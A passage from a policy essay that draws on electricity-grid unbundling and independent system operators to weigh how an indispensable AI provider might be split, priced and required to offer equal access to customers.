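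Owners can also threaten to leave. Peskoe reports hearing many accounts of such threats but says that nobody puts them in writing, so this is the weakest part of the evidence. But the risk is real. PJM itself told FERC in 2000 that if owners could withdraw without notice, the "constant overhanging threat" could undermine its independence. Owners need FERC's approval to leave, and FERC has granted it, as when Louisville Gas and Electric left MISO in 2006.

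The owners reply, mainly on legal grounds, that they joined voluntarily, handed over the powers listed in their agreements and kept the rest. FERC accepted this argument in the PJM dispute. A federal appeals court had already ruled in 2002 that FERC could not make utilities give up their filing rights as a condition of joining, as Blumsack and colleagues explain. The utilities' trade association has since asked FERC to go further and end competitive bidding for regional lines, so that the local utility would have the first right to build them.

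This reply is convincing about who holds the rights, but it does not show that an operator can be independent when the owners hold them. PJM's position in 2020 suggests that it could not be independent on planning. Peskoe criticizes the powers the owners kept, but still prefers the operators to direct control by utilities, because the operators publish far more information and have no power plants to protect. In AI, too, much would depend on the contract between the provider and its operator, above all on whether the owners could cancel it.

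### Buying the operator

Britain had a different conflict of interest. National Grid owned the high-voltage lines in England and Wales and also operated the system, but it did not compete with the power plants that used it. The worry was that its system operator gave the government strategic advice about the energy system, and recommending more lines could bring its parent more business.

National Grid put the system operator into a separate company in 2019. The UK government bought that company five years later, while National Grid kept its lines. The government's *New publicly owned National Energy System Operator to pave the way* gives the agreed enterprise value as £630 million, before closing adjustments. The government expected to recover most of the cost through existing charges on energy bills, which had previously gone to National Grid. The new body, NESO, started work on October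 1, 2024.

Little changed inside the company at first. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2024) noted that NESO was in practice the same company under a new owner, with a broader role in planning. That role now covers gas as well as electricity. The legal separation of 2019 probably made the sale simpler, because an operator with its own staff and accounts is much easier to buy than a department of a larger company.

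Public ownership replaced a commercial conflict of interest with a possible political one. *Unlocking economic benefits of energy transition only possible with bold action* (NESO, 2025) describes NESO as a not-for-profit public corporation that is "operationally independent" of the government. But the government owns NESO and also sets energy policy. In August 2024, before NESO opened, the government commissioned advice on how to reach its target of clean power by 2030. An operator might find it awkward to tell its owner that the target is a mistake.

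### Three European models

After the 2003 rules disappointed, the EU offered its members three stronger models. The default, in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/72/EC* (2009), was ownership unbundling. From March 3, 2012, the company that owned a grid had to run it, and nobody could control both that company and a business that generated or supplied power. Countries whose grid already belonged to an integrated company, meaning one that also generated or sold power, could choose one of two alternatives:

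- Independent system operator. The integrated company keeps the grid as property, while a separate body runs it, grants access and collects the charges.
- Independent transmission operator (ITO). The grid stays in the integrated group as a subsidiary that owns its assets and employs its own staff, with detailed rules to keep its managers independent of the parent.

Most EU countries chose separate owners. *Status review TSO/DSO unbundling* (2024), from the Council of European Energy Regulators, lists grid companies as of April 2022. In electricity, 17 EU countries had only ownership-unbundled operators. Four, including France and Hungary, had only independent transmission operators (ITOs), while Austria and Germany had some of each. Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta had exemptions, and the list leaves out Ireland.

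The count by company includes Norway and North Macedonia:

| Model | Electricity operators | Gas operators |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership unbundling | 27 | 27 |
| Independent transmission operator | 8 | 18 |
| Independent system operator | 0 | 3 |

No electricity operator was certified under the independent system operator (ISO) model, the European model closest to PJM. The nearest case was Cyprus, where a separate body runs a grid it does not own, but under the country's exemption. The three gas operations certified as ISOs were in Spain and Poland. Poland's gas network company owns most of the pipes it runs and also operates the Polish section of the Yamal pipeline as an ISO.

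The model is unpopular, possibly because the integrated company gives up control of the grid but keeps its money tied up in it. An ITO lets the company keep more control, and selling the grid gives it cash. American utilities found the independent operator easier to accept, perhaps because they negotiated what they would keep.

Three operators changed model between summer 2018 and the survey. A Greek gas company, an Italian gas company and the Latvian electricity operator all moved from ITO to ownership unbundling. The Italian change followed a takeover, so not all of these were decisions about good governance.

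Even under ownership unbundling, someone has to judge how much shared ownership is too much. State Grid, the Chinese state power company, is a strategic investor in the Greek electricity operator and also had stakes in renewable plants that made up 0.73 percent of Greece's generating capacity. The Greek regulator allowed this. The plants already had priority on the grid and received regulated prices, so State Grid had little to gain by steering the operator in their favor. In the earlier example's terms, s was above zero but multiplied a number close to zero.

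New businesses can bring back the conflict of interest that separation was meant to remove. CEER found that 15 countries had legal exceptions that let transmission operators own or run energy storage in some circumstances, although a large battery can compete with a power plant. More than half of the regulators surveyed also reported hydrogen projects that involved their network companies. Separation rules that suit the industry when they become law may therefore need revising ten years later, and probably much sooner in AI.

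### Investment, prices and lost coordination

Openreach offers the most suggestive evidence that separation raises investment. Full-fiber broadband availability in the UK rose from 6 percent in 2018, the year of legal separation, to more than 60 percent in 2024, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring Openreach’s independence* (2024). Advanced Television's *Ofcom* (2025) reported that it had reached about three-quarters of homes by September 2025.

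This cannot all be credited to separation. Over the same years, Ofcom introduced new rules to encourage investment, including access to Openreach's ducts and poles, and competitors built fiber networks. Openreach may have built quickly because it feared losing customers to them. The figures don't show how much fiber Britain would have had under the old arrangement, but they do rule out the prediction that a network company would stop investing if its parent had less say.

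The effect on prices is harder still to isolate. Comparing electricity bills in France, which kept an integrated group, and Spain, which did not, would mostly pick up differences in power plants, taxes and fuel. Comparing each country's prices before and after it changed model would be better, but European countries opened their wholesale and retail markets around the time they separated their networks, and few operators have changed model since. Countries also chose their own models, so those that sold their grids may have differed from the start in ways that affect prices.

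Separation also has a drawback, because an integrated company can plan the network and the businesses that use it together. Suppose a city needs more power at peak times, and either a $50 million line or a $30 million battery would provide it. An integrated utility could choose the battery. A separate grid company that earns a return only on lines would prefer the line, and someone would have to arrange a contract with a battery owner to save the $20 million. Without that contract, the city can end up with the more expensive option even if the grid company treats every business fairly.

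Ofcom came across this cost in Northern Ireland, where Openreach does not operate. One unit of BT runs the network there, and its engineers work both for BT and on Openreach's behalf. Ofcom found in 2017 that this arrangement generally worked well and that service compared well with Openreach's elsewhere in the UK. It let BT keep the shared workforce and relied on separate rules and closer monitoring to protect competitors.

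## Where an AI provider could be divided and who would pay for new models

On a grid, the obvious place to divide is between the power lines and the power plants. But an AI provider could be divided in at least four places, and each division would end a different conflict of interest.

| Cut | The operator would hold | The owner would keep | Conflict it would end | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
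| Cloud from models | Data centers and chips | Models and applications | A cloud company favoring its own models over other laboratories' | Money and computing power for new laboratories |
| Models from applications | Running models and the metered access to them | Chatbots, coding tools and other products | A provider favoring its own products over its customers' | Lessons from use, and joint design of model and product |
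| Training from inference | The servers that answer requests | Research and training | A provider taking chips from its customers to train its next model | Shared chips and engineers |
| Custody of the weights from their commercial use | The master copy of the weights | Sales, prices and contracts | An owner withdrawing a model, or threatening to | A single place to guard |

Legal scholars and policy researchers have proposed separate owners for clouds and models, and sometimes for models and applications. None of them proposes an independent operator between the owners. Nobody appears to have proposed separating training from inference or placing the weights in separate custody, so the case for those divisions has to rest on how AI companies work.

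### Cloud from models

Amazon, Microsoft and Google collect almost two-thirds of the revenue from cloud computing, the business of renting out computing power from data centers, according to *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* in Issues in Science and Technology. All three also make AI models, so a laboratory may rent its chips from a competitor. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites a Federal Trade Commission finding that one of the largest cloud companies gave a startup lower priority for scarce chips so that the company could serve its partner, a big model developer.

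Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, propose separating cloud computing from the businesses that build on it, including AI models. Cloud companies would then sell computing power as a commodity, much like electricity, and would have no models of their own to favor. One of their precedents is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped American railroads from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they held a stake. They argue that separation is easier to enforce than a rule of equal treatment, because a regulator can easily see whether a company owns a forbidden business.

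*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) turned the idea into draft legislation. The draft would separate raw computing power and the basic platforms that programmers build on from AI models, AI applications and finished software. The separated companies could not share staff or directors. An agency would sort the products into the two groups (Amazon's cloud alone lists 356), but the duty to separate would not depend on the agency finishing the sorting.

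The draft exempts companies that use their data centers only for themselves. Ramzanali defends the exemption as practical, because firms of every size still run some of their own computers, but concedes that it leaves some integration in place. Meta could keep building data centers for its own models. A laboratory that stopped renting data centers and built its own would also be exempt, even though it would then own both the data centers and the models.

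AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists a wider range of options. Lawmakers could keep cloud companies out of the market for general-purpose models, make the big technology companies sell their cloud businesses, keep model companies out of other AI markets, or stop chip designers from investing in AI developers. The institute does not choose among them or estimate their costs.

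Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, objects that ties between cloud providers and AI laboratories are mostly an efficient division of labor. Microsoft committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, along with the computing power to train and run its models. Barnett doubts that venture capitalists would have taken such a large risk, and a company with no revenue could hardly have sold shares to the public. On this account, the partnership created a competitor and may have helped OpenAI overtake Google, whose researchers had invented the underlying technology. Barnett adds that the ties were looser than critics assumed. OpenAI stopped buying computing power exclusively from Microsoft in January 2025, and that June it signed up with Google's cloud and another provider, CoreWeave.

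This argument is persuasive about how OpenAI got started, but less so about a laboratory large enough to be indispensable. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's filing for a stock market listing, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. But laboratories still raise some of their money from suppliers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic, so AI Now's limit on chip designers would close off one source of funding.

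Ramzanali argues that the cloud companies' shareholders might even gain from a breakup, because investors often value a conglomerate at less than the sum of its parts. That may be right about share prices, but it doesn't explain who would pay for Google's models after its cloud business was split off.

A larger problem is that separating clouds from models would not address the conflict between a model provider and the customers it competes with. Of the three leading laboratories, only Google owns a major cloud, so the separation would leave Anthropic and OpenAI much as they are. A company that built its product on OpenAI's models while competing with ChatGPT would be no safer.

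This division could still protect an indispensable laboratory from its suppliers. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX's xAI division, a direct competitor, under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. If Anthropic were indispensable, a dispute between the two companies would also affect its users.

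### Models from applications

Windsurf, a startup that made a coding tool, depended on Anthropic as a model supplier. Its users could choose among several models, but the default ran on Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, according to Ramzanali and Rajan, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was ending direct access to some Claude models. Some frustrated users left for competing tools.

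Anthropic said it was saving capacity for lasting partnerships. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told a conference that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had its own coding tool, Claude Code. The episode shows that a provider can quickly cut off a customer when their interests diverge, but it does not show which of Anthropic's motives mattered most. Windsurf could still offer other models, so Anthropic was not indispensable to it.

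If an independent operator had been running Anthropic's models, with Anthropic keeping Claude Code and buying access on the same terms as Windsurf, the operator would have had no coding tool to favor. It would also have had no reason to care whether Windsurf's new owner was a rival laboratory.

Separating Claude from Anthropic's applications would have solved only half of the problem. The company that owned Claude would still have competed with OpenAI's models, so it would still have had Kaplan's reason to refuse. This is an argument for an independent operator rather than a new owner, at least where the customer belongs to a competing model developer.

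Smaller investments can also create conflicts of interest. OpenAI's startup fund invested in Harvey, a legal technology company that uses models from OpenAI and other providers. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that this gives OpenAI a reason to favor Harvey over other legal startups. An authority would have to decide how large a stake to allow, as the Greek energy regulator did with State Grid.

The split would also weaken the link between a product's users and the people who train its model. A laboratory that runs a popular coding tool can see where the model goes wrong and correct it in the next version. Contracts already limit this for business customers. *AI value chain*, an analysis on the blog of the AI company Shisa, found that all four major providers promise not to train on business customers' content by default. When customers use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI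 cannot access their data. So most of the lost feedback would probably come from the laboratory's own products, and a contract could let the laboratory keep learning from those, with users' consent.

Joint engineering of models and products would be harder to replace after a split. A coding tool combines a model with software that opens files, runs programs and checks the results. If the model keeps misusing a command, a company that owns both can retrain the model, change the command or do some of each. If separate companies owned the model and the software, they would have to agree on who was at fault and who should pay for the repair.

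*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a market much like the one this cut would create. A single provider with no product of its own sells to two competing application companies. Each company pays to fine-tune the provider's model (training it further on specialist data) and then pays for every use. If policy pushes the two companies to compete harder on price, each gains less from fine-tuning, and quality can fall. In the model, such a policy helps consumers only when computing or preparing the data is expensive, while policies that increase competition on quality, such as stopping companies from exaggerating what their products can do, always help consumers.

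That result comes from theory, with two companies and one provider, and does not predict what would happen in a real market. But it is a reason not to judge a separation by prices alone. For example, a legal assistant that costs 20 percent less may be a bad bargain if its maker has stopped training it on case law.

### Training from inference

Under this division, a laboratory would develop models and license them to an operator, which would run them for customers on its own servers.

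A laboratory short of chips must choose between answering its customers faster and training its next model sooner. An operator that only ran models would have no training project to put ahead of its customers.

Something like this division already exists, because companies other than the developer can host leading models. Ramzanali and Rajan note that customers can get Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and GPT-5 through Microsoft's. But these hosts are far from independent, because they invest in the developers and sell AI products themselves.

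Separating the operator from the laboratory would make it harder to share chips between serving customers and training models. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips, and its customers need 80,000 of them for the twelve busiest hours of the day and 40,000 for the other twelve. Training uses the rest, which is 20,000 chips for half the day and 60,000 for the other half, or 40,000 on average. If a separate operator takes the 80,000 chips it needs for the busy hours, the laboratory keeps 20,000. Training loses half its computing power, while 40,000 of the operator's chips sit idle for twelve hours a day. The operator could rent those chips back to the laboratory, but the two would need a contract with clear rules about who gets them when demand is high.

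Training and inference also overlap. Laboratories train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks and rewarding the successful attempts, and every attempt uses inference. A laboratory would therefore need its own servers, and an inspector would have to check that it was not secretly using them to serve favored customers. The license would also have to set a deadline for handing over each new model. Otherwise the laboratory could keep its best model for its own products for six months and still comply with the separation.

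### Custody of the weights

A custodian could hold the master copy of a model's weights and decide who may copy them, while the owner kept selling access and setting prices. This would protect users if the owner went bankrupt, retired a model they relied on or threatened to withdraw it, because the custodian could authorize another company to run the model. It would not prevent favoritism, because the owner would still decide whose requests its servers answered first.

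Exclusive control is harder to establish over model weights than over a power line. A line stands in one place and carries a limited amount of power, and its owner cannot run a secret duplicate. A grid operator can control the line without possessing it by telling the owner's staff when to open or close a switch, and instruments along the line show whether they obeyed. Weights are a file, so the owner can give a custodian one copy and keep using another, and the custodian could not detect this from its own copy. To have exclusive control, the custodian would need every copy, including those the laboratory's researchers use to develop the next model.

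Copies are also easy to steal, and stolen copies can't be recovered with any certainty. Qian and colleagues describe how providers protect their weights today by having customers send data to the provider's servers for fine-tuning and keeping the resulting model there. Each additional holder of the weights gives thieves another target. If each of two sites had an independent 2 percent chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance of losing them from at least one would be 1 − 0.98², or nearly 4 percent. That would be a serious added risk for a model that could help someone break into computer networks.

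However, model weights are useless without chips, and serving millions of people takes a great many chips. A data center is also much harder to hide than a file. An operator that wanted to control access would therefore do better to control the servers than the weights. Separate custody of the weights makes more sense as insurance against the owner's failure than as a way to keep service fair.

AI models have a large advantage over power lines because they are easy to copy. Two operators can run the same model at the same time, while two companies sharing a power line must split its capacity. The developer would pay the training cost once, and the operators could compete to answer queries cheaply, which would limit the monopoly to training.

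### How a grid operator pays its way

Separation alone does not limit prices. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that a separated platform can still choose which customers to serve or charge them prohibitive prices. Regulators have therefore sometimes set prices as well, to prevent monopoly pricing while leaving investors a reasonable return.

A grid operator's fees have to cover only its own running costs. If an operator spent $400 million a year and its users moved 800 million megawatt-hours, a fee of 50 cents per megawatt-hour would be enough. The power lines cost far more, but the utilities that own them raise the money and recover it from customers over decades.

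Regulators usually set the owners' charges by cost of service. They work out the revenue a company needs in a year, R, as

R = O + D + T + rB

Here O is operating cost, D is depreciation (the part of the assets' original cost charged to that year), T is tax, and B is the asset base (the investment the company has not yet recovered). The regulator allows a rate of return, r, on that base. Dividing R by expected sales gives an average price.

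Suppose an AI provider has $100 billion of chips, buildings and models. It spends $15 billion a year on operations, pays no tax and is allowed to earn a 10 percent return. The table shows its first-year finances, in billions of dollars, if the assets last four years and if they last forty, as a power line might.

| | Four-year life | Forty-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (O) | 15 | 15 |
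| Depreciation (D) | 25 | 2.5 |
| Tax (T) | 0 | 0 |
| Return (rB) | 10 | 10 |
| Required revenue (R) | 50 | 27.5 |

The provider with short-lived assets needs almost twice as much revenue, although its investors earn the same $10 billion in that first year. The revenue it needs falls to $47.5 billion in the second year because customers have paid off a quarter of the assets, but then it has to buy replacements. Halving the rate of return would save customers only $5 billion of the $50 billion. A regulator would affect prices more by setting the assumed life of the assets and deciding which ones to count.

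How a regulator accounts for training can change how much customers pay and when. If a training run costs $20 billion and the regulator treats it as an operating cost, customers pay all $20 billion that year. If the regulator treats it as an asset with a two-year life, they pay $12 billion in the first year and $11 billion in the second. This raises the total by $3 billion and shifts some of the cost to people who become customers later. A two-year life would be hard to justify if a competitor's model made the new model obsolete after eight months.

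### What the laboratories earn now

The $50 billion in the example is realistic. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI told investors it ended September 2026 with annualized revenue of about that much. Over the whole third quarter, its revenue was $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so its adjusted costs were $20.9 billion, more than twice its revenue.

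If a regulator had let OpenAI recover all of those costs, average prices would have had to more than double, even if investors earned no return and no customers left. But customers would have left. Dina reports that price cuts were one reason OpenAI's revenue had picked up. Cost-of-service regulation is supposed to hold down a monopolist's prices, but here it would have raised them, because investors were covering part of the costs.

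Not all of the $20.9 billion would belong in R, because some of it paid for research on future models. A regulator could leave that part out and charge customers only for the service they were using, but it would have to know which chips and engineers worked on which model.

OpenAI was already losing money in 2025, when it spent $34 billion and took in $13.07 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. The figures come from accounts that a journalist obtained and the Financial Times verified. Close to half of the spending went to Microsoft, which was also an investor in OpenAI. A regulator would want to know whether Microsoft's prices were fair, because any overpayment would end up in customers' bills.

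Anthropic came much closer than OpenAI to covering its costs, with third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The two companies' revenues are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full and OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. Anthropic's results still show that a leading laboratory can roughly break even at market prices, though its position can change quickly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the third-quarter loss followed a profit.

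Anthropic has also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to Mowshowitz, which is nearly twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If Anthropic came under price regulation, the regulator would have to decide whether customers must pay for contracts that executives had signed in the hope of rapid growth. Making customers pay would leave them covering the losses if that growth fell short, but disallowing the contracts could bankrupt a provider they could not do without.

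### Who would fund the next model

A regulated 10 percent return suits a power line, because engineers know that the line will work. A new model may turn out no better than the old one. Suppose it costs $20 billion and has an even chance of being worthless. Investors who want an average return of 10 percent after a year need a success to pay $44 billion. A regulator who allows 10 percent on successful models would limit that payment to $22 billion. Investors would then get back an average of $11 billion on the $20 billion they put in, so they would not fund the model.

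The regulator could instead include failed models in the asset base. Investors would then be willing to pay for new models, but customers would carry the risk, and the company would have less reason to abandon a bad project. Because of this risk, utility regulators often ask whether spending was prudent when the company made it. They can compare the cost of a transmission line with that of many similar lines, but few people outside the leading laboratories could judge a $20 billion training run, and most of those who could would work for a competitor.

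The formula also gives a company little reward for saving money. If better methods cut the provider's asset base from $100 billion to $80 billion, its allowed return would fall from $10 billion to $8 billion. Much of the progress in AI has come from getting more out of each chip, so the formula would discourage the work that customers would most want the provider to do.

Money for new models now comes from investors hoping for large profits and from companies with other profitable businesses. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* cites a Bloomberg estimate that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon would spend $610 billion on capital projects in 2026, about triple the figure two years earlier. Separating cloud businesses from model developers would cut off some of that support, and capping the return on successful models would deter investors. A government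 that did both would need another source of money.

Customers could pay a surcharge for research, but raising $20 billion a year from customers who together pay $50 billion would take a surcharge of 40 percent. Taxpayers could pay instead, though the government would then choose which research to fund while also regulating the company that does it.

A regulator could also control only the price of the model that users already depended on and leave the prices of newer models unregulated. Investors in a successful new model could earn their $44 billion, and users who didn't need it could stay with the old one at a regulated price. The provider would have an incentive to let service on the old model get worse, so the operator would need control of the servers that ran it and enough chips to run it well. Security teams and others who need the newest model would get no protection from high prices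 until the regulator controlled its price too, and if investors expected that to happen soon, they would again be reluctant to fund new models.

Separating training from inference would let laboratories compete to supply new models. The operator would run the service at a regulated price and license the best models, paying their developers a royalty for each query. Investors would bear the cost of failures and keep the profits from successes. If a model cost $20 billion and answered two trillion queries, a royalty of 1 cent per query would only recover its cost. Earning the $44 billion that the investors required would take about 2.2 cents per query. The arrangement works only if several laboratories can offer a good enough model. If only one could, it could demand almost any royalty, and the regulator would again have to decide what a risky training run was worth.

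## Deciding who gets access and on what terms

No matter where an authority split an AI provider, whoever ran the models would still need rules about which customers to serve and how well. Grid operators publish a tariff, give affiliates and rivals equal terms, put new connections in a queue, and follow a set order for disconnecting customers in a shortage. The tariff and the equal terms would carry over to AI fairly easily, but the queue has worked badly even on the grid. None of these rules was written for customers who might be dangerous to serve.

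### The tariff

A tariff is a public document that sets out what a network sells, at what price and on what conditions. FERC requires the public utilities it regulates to keep an open-access tariff on file if they own, control or operate interstate power lines. The terms must be "just, reasonable, and not unduly discriminatory", a standard that Wiseman and McHale trace through federal electricity law in *Governing the Energy Bottleneck*. The word "unduly" allows differences in treatment that have a good reason. For instance, when a line is crowded, customers who bought cheaper non-firm service lose it before customers who paid for firm service.

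Vague tariffs leave room for abuse. When FERC (2008) tightened the standard terms, it argued that more specific duties would give utilities fewer opportunities to discriminate and make discrimination easier to detect. For example, a utility that must calculate spare capacity by a published method can't switch methods when a rival asks for service.

The tariff also has a reciprocity rule. City-owned utilities and most cooperatives do not have to file tariffs of their own, but if they use another utility's tariff, they must offer that utility comparable service in return, as FindLaw explains. Under a similar rule in AI, OpenAI could buy access to Claude only if it sold its own models to Anthropic on comparable terms. This would make open access fairer between near equals, but it would offer little to an indispensable provider, which by definition has something the others lack.

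### A neutrality rule for AI models

AI providers already publish prices, usually per token, but the terms that decide whether a customer's product works well are harder to see. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson and Celani (2026) list such terms, including speed, error rates, limits on how much text a model can take in, and access to new features and versions. A provider might give a rival worse terms without wanting to drive it out. They cite research suggesting that a dominant company can do best by keeping rivals "living but not thriving", because a wide choice of products attracts users to its platform.

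In January 2026 Ramzanali and Rajan published draft legislation against this. It would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in price, speed, rate limits, reliability and access to model versions. They adapted the wording from the Communications Act of 1934, which governed the telephone monopoly. The provider's own applications, its investors, its partners and the companies it invests in would all count as customers. If ChatGPT received a new model six weeks before outside developers did, OpenAI would have to justify the delay.

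The draft also prohibits some practices outright. A provider could not give its affiliates first access to scarce chips, charge customers for switching to another model, force them to buy an unrelated product along with the model, or use their confidential business information to compete with them. It would have to publish its prices, its grounds for refusing service and its rules for prioritizing requests. It could still charge more for faster service.

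This is close to a grid tariff, except that the provider would set the terms without advance approval, and an agency or court would decide later whether they were unreasonable. The draft leaves the choice of agency to Congress.

Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, make the economic case for such a rule. Wheeler is a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone and broadband companies. They report that nine in ten startups in startup incubator Y Combinator's summer 2025 group were built around AI, and that nearly all depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. They accept that model providers will build applications, and object only when a provider uses its control of a model to hold back competing applications. They note that the European Commission recently decided not to extend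 the Digital Markets Act to generative AI.

The figures show that startups depend on three companies as a group. A startup that can switch among the three is much safer than one tied to a single provider, so the evidence supports a conduct rule for the whole market better than it supports an independent operator for one company.

The two proposals differ on whom to cover. Ramzanali and Rajan would apply their rule to anyone who offers a model, including a new laboratory with ten customers. Besanson and Celani would apply theirs only once there is evidence that many products depend on the provider, that close substitutes perform persistently worse, and that the provider has expanded into its customers' markets. The narrower rule fits an indispensable provider better and spares small laboratories the paperwork.

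Besanson and Celani also describe how to test for equal treatment. An auditor would compare the provider's own applications with outside customers in the same region, at similar load and on the same paid tier. If outside customers' slowest responses or refusal rates were, say, more than 15 percent worse over a week, the provider would have to explain why. Some explanations would be sound, since an application in the same data center as the model will get faster answers. But 15 percent is a generous margin. It adds 0.3 seconds to a two-second request, so a coding agent that makes 200 requests in a row would finish a minute later than its rival.

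### What the providers would say

Providers would probably object that equal access would make them help competitors build rival models. Brookings documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid customers from using their services for this purpose. Anthropic's terms go further and bar customers from building any "competing product or service" without its approval, which could cover a coding tool or a legal assistant. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI, saying OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before launch. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor.

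The objection is strong when a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers, because it could cheaply copy what Anthropic spent a great deal to develop. A tariff could ban that use and still require the provider to sell access for everything else. The ban would depend on how a customer used the model, regardless of who owned the customer.

Windsurf, the coding startup that lost access to Claude when OpenAI was about to buy the company, would probably have kept its access under such a tariff. Ramzanali and Rajan say their own draft would also have protected Windsurf, but that is less certain. Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was not "similarly situated" to other customers, and the draft does not define the phrase.

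Providers could also argue that customers are free to leave, but an authority would consider an independent operator only if it had already found that customers could not leave in time. For now, Brookings largely agrees that they can. A coding startup that loses one leading model can turn to another, and the investor Martin Casado estimates an 80 percent chance that a startup seeking money from his firm uses a Chinese open model. A neutrality rule would need new legislation, because US competition law often lets even a monopolist refuse to deal with a rival.

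Economists also object that a provider may have no reason to discriminate against rivals. Suppose users would pay $30 a month for a rival's coding tool but only $20 for the provider's own. Ignoring running costs, the provider makes more by charging the rival nearly $30 for access than by shutting it out. But if a regulator caps the access charge at $10, the provider makes more by shutting the rival out and selling its own tool for $20. A government that controlled an AI provider's prices would therefore need an equal-access rule more than a government that didn't.

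### Prices and auctions

Even with a fair tariff, grid operators have to manage busy hours, and they do much of this through price. Suppose three plants of 50 megawatts each offer power at $20, $40 and $90 per megawatt-hour. When demand is 90 megawatts, the operator takes all of the first plant's output and 40 megawatts from the second, and every seller receives $40 per megawatt-hour. When demand is 120 megawatts, the operator also needs 20 megawatts from the third plant, and the price for every seller rises to $90. Demand has risen by a third, but the cost of an hour's power has tripled, from $3,600 to $10,800.

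Suppose that 30 of the 120 megawatts would go to a data center whose owner would pause work if the price rose above $60. The operator can run the two cheaper plants at full output, give the data center the 10 megawatts left over and set the price at $60. The operator doesn't have to judge whether the data center matters less than other customers, because it can rely on the owner's bid.

AI providers mostly charge fixed prices and limit how much each customer can use per minute. When demand is high, the provider decides whose requests wait. An auction could replace some of these private decisions, and one has already been proposed for the computing power that AI services run on. Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, describes an exchange planned by OneChronos, which builds trading systems, and Auctionomics, Nobel-winning economist Paul Milgrom's company. Buyers now tend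 to call a cloud company for a quote. On the exchange, they could bid for combinations, such as eight uninterrupted hours on the newest chips or twelve on older ones at a lower price.

Suppose one laboratory will pay $100 for two consecutive hours but nothing for a single hour, while one smaller company bids $60 for the first hour and another bids $30 for the second. The exchange should give the laboratory both hours, because $100 is more than the smaller companies' combined $90. If the second company's bid were $50, the two smaller companies should win with a total of $110. Selling each hour separately could easily produce the wrong result, because the laboratory would risk paying for one hour and losing the other.

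The exchange would also let buyers resell time they didn't need and agree on prices for future months, which would make large data centers less risky to finance. Salmon concedes that an open market might increase demand faster than supply and push prices up.

An auction of chips would not give anyone access to a particular model, but an independent operator could also auction capacity on its models. It would need to limit how much any one buyer could take, so that the provider could not buy capacity just to hold back its rivals. Suppose a rival could earn $50 from an hour of capacity. The provider's own application might earn only $40 from it, but gain another $15 because the rival's product would be slower without it. The provider would then outbid the rival, even though the rival would earn more from using the hour. An auction also favors whoever can pay most, and a trading firm can usually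 pay more than a public hospital.

### The queue

Before a new power plant can connect to the grid, engineers have to study how it would affect the system. For years most operators studied requests in the order they arrived. Applying was cheap, so developers filed speculative requests to hold a place in line. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, 13 percent was running by the end of 2025 and 75 percent had been withdrawn, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures that the American Public Power Association reported in July 2026. When a project withdraws, the operator may have to redo the studies for projects behind it.

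The typical wait from request to operation grew from 22 months for projects that opened in 2008 to 36 months for those that opened in 2015 and 55 months (4.6 years) for those that opened in 2024, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025). Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports a median of 5.5 years for projects completed in 2025 and 4.8 years for those completed in the first half of 2026. If the two sources measure waits in the same way, the recent improvement has only brought waits back to roughly their 2024 level.

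FERC overhauled the process in 2023. Operators now study projects in groups, and developers must pay deposits, show that their projects are ready and pay penalties if they withdraw, as S&P Global (2026) describes. California's queue has since halved, from 363 gigawatts in 2023 to 182 in 2026. Some of the decline elsewhere is administrative. For example, PJM removed 353 projects totaling 43 gigawatts in spring 2026 because their developers had not reapplied under the new process. Developers with poor prospects are also giving up sooner, which is a better sign that the overhaul is working. Projects that withdrew in early 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 40 months for those that withdrew in 2024.

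Data centers have since exposed another gap in the tariffs. In June 2026 FERC gave six grid operators 60 days to justify their terms for very large power users or propose new ones, because the existing terms were unclear and inconsistent. One idea, which Latitude Media's *FERC to grid operators connect large loads to transmission faster* attributes to Energy Secretary Chris Wright, would move large users to the front of the queue if they agreed to cut their consumption at peak times. Their studies could then take as little as 60 days. Wiseman and McHale report that large users have resisted attempts to make such a commitment mandatory.

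A small AI customer can start using a model within minutes, so a queue would form mainly for large blocks of reserved capacity. A wait of nearly five years would be too long, because laboratories would replace the model several times before the customer reached the front. An operator should charge deposits from the start, proportional to the size of the request, to deter hoarding without shutting out startups. It could also offer faster entry to customers who accept interruptions.

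### An order of disconnection

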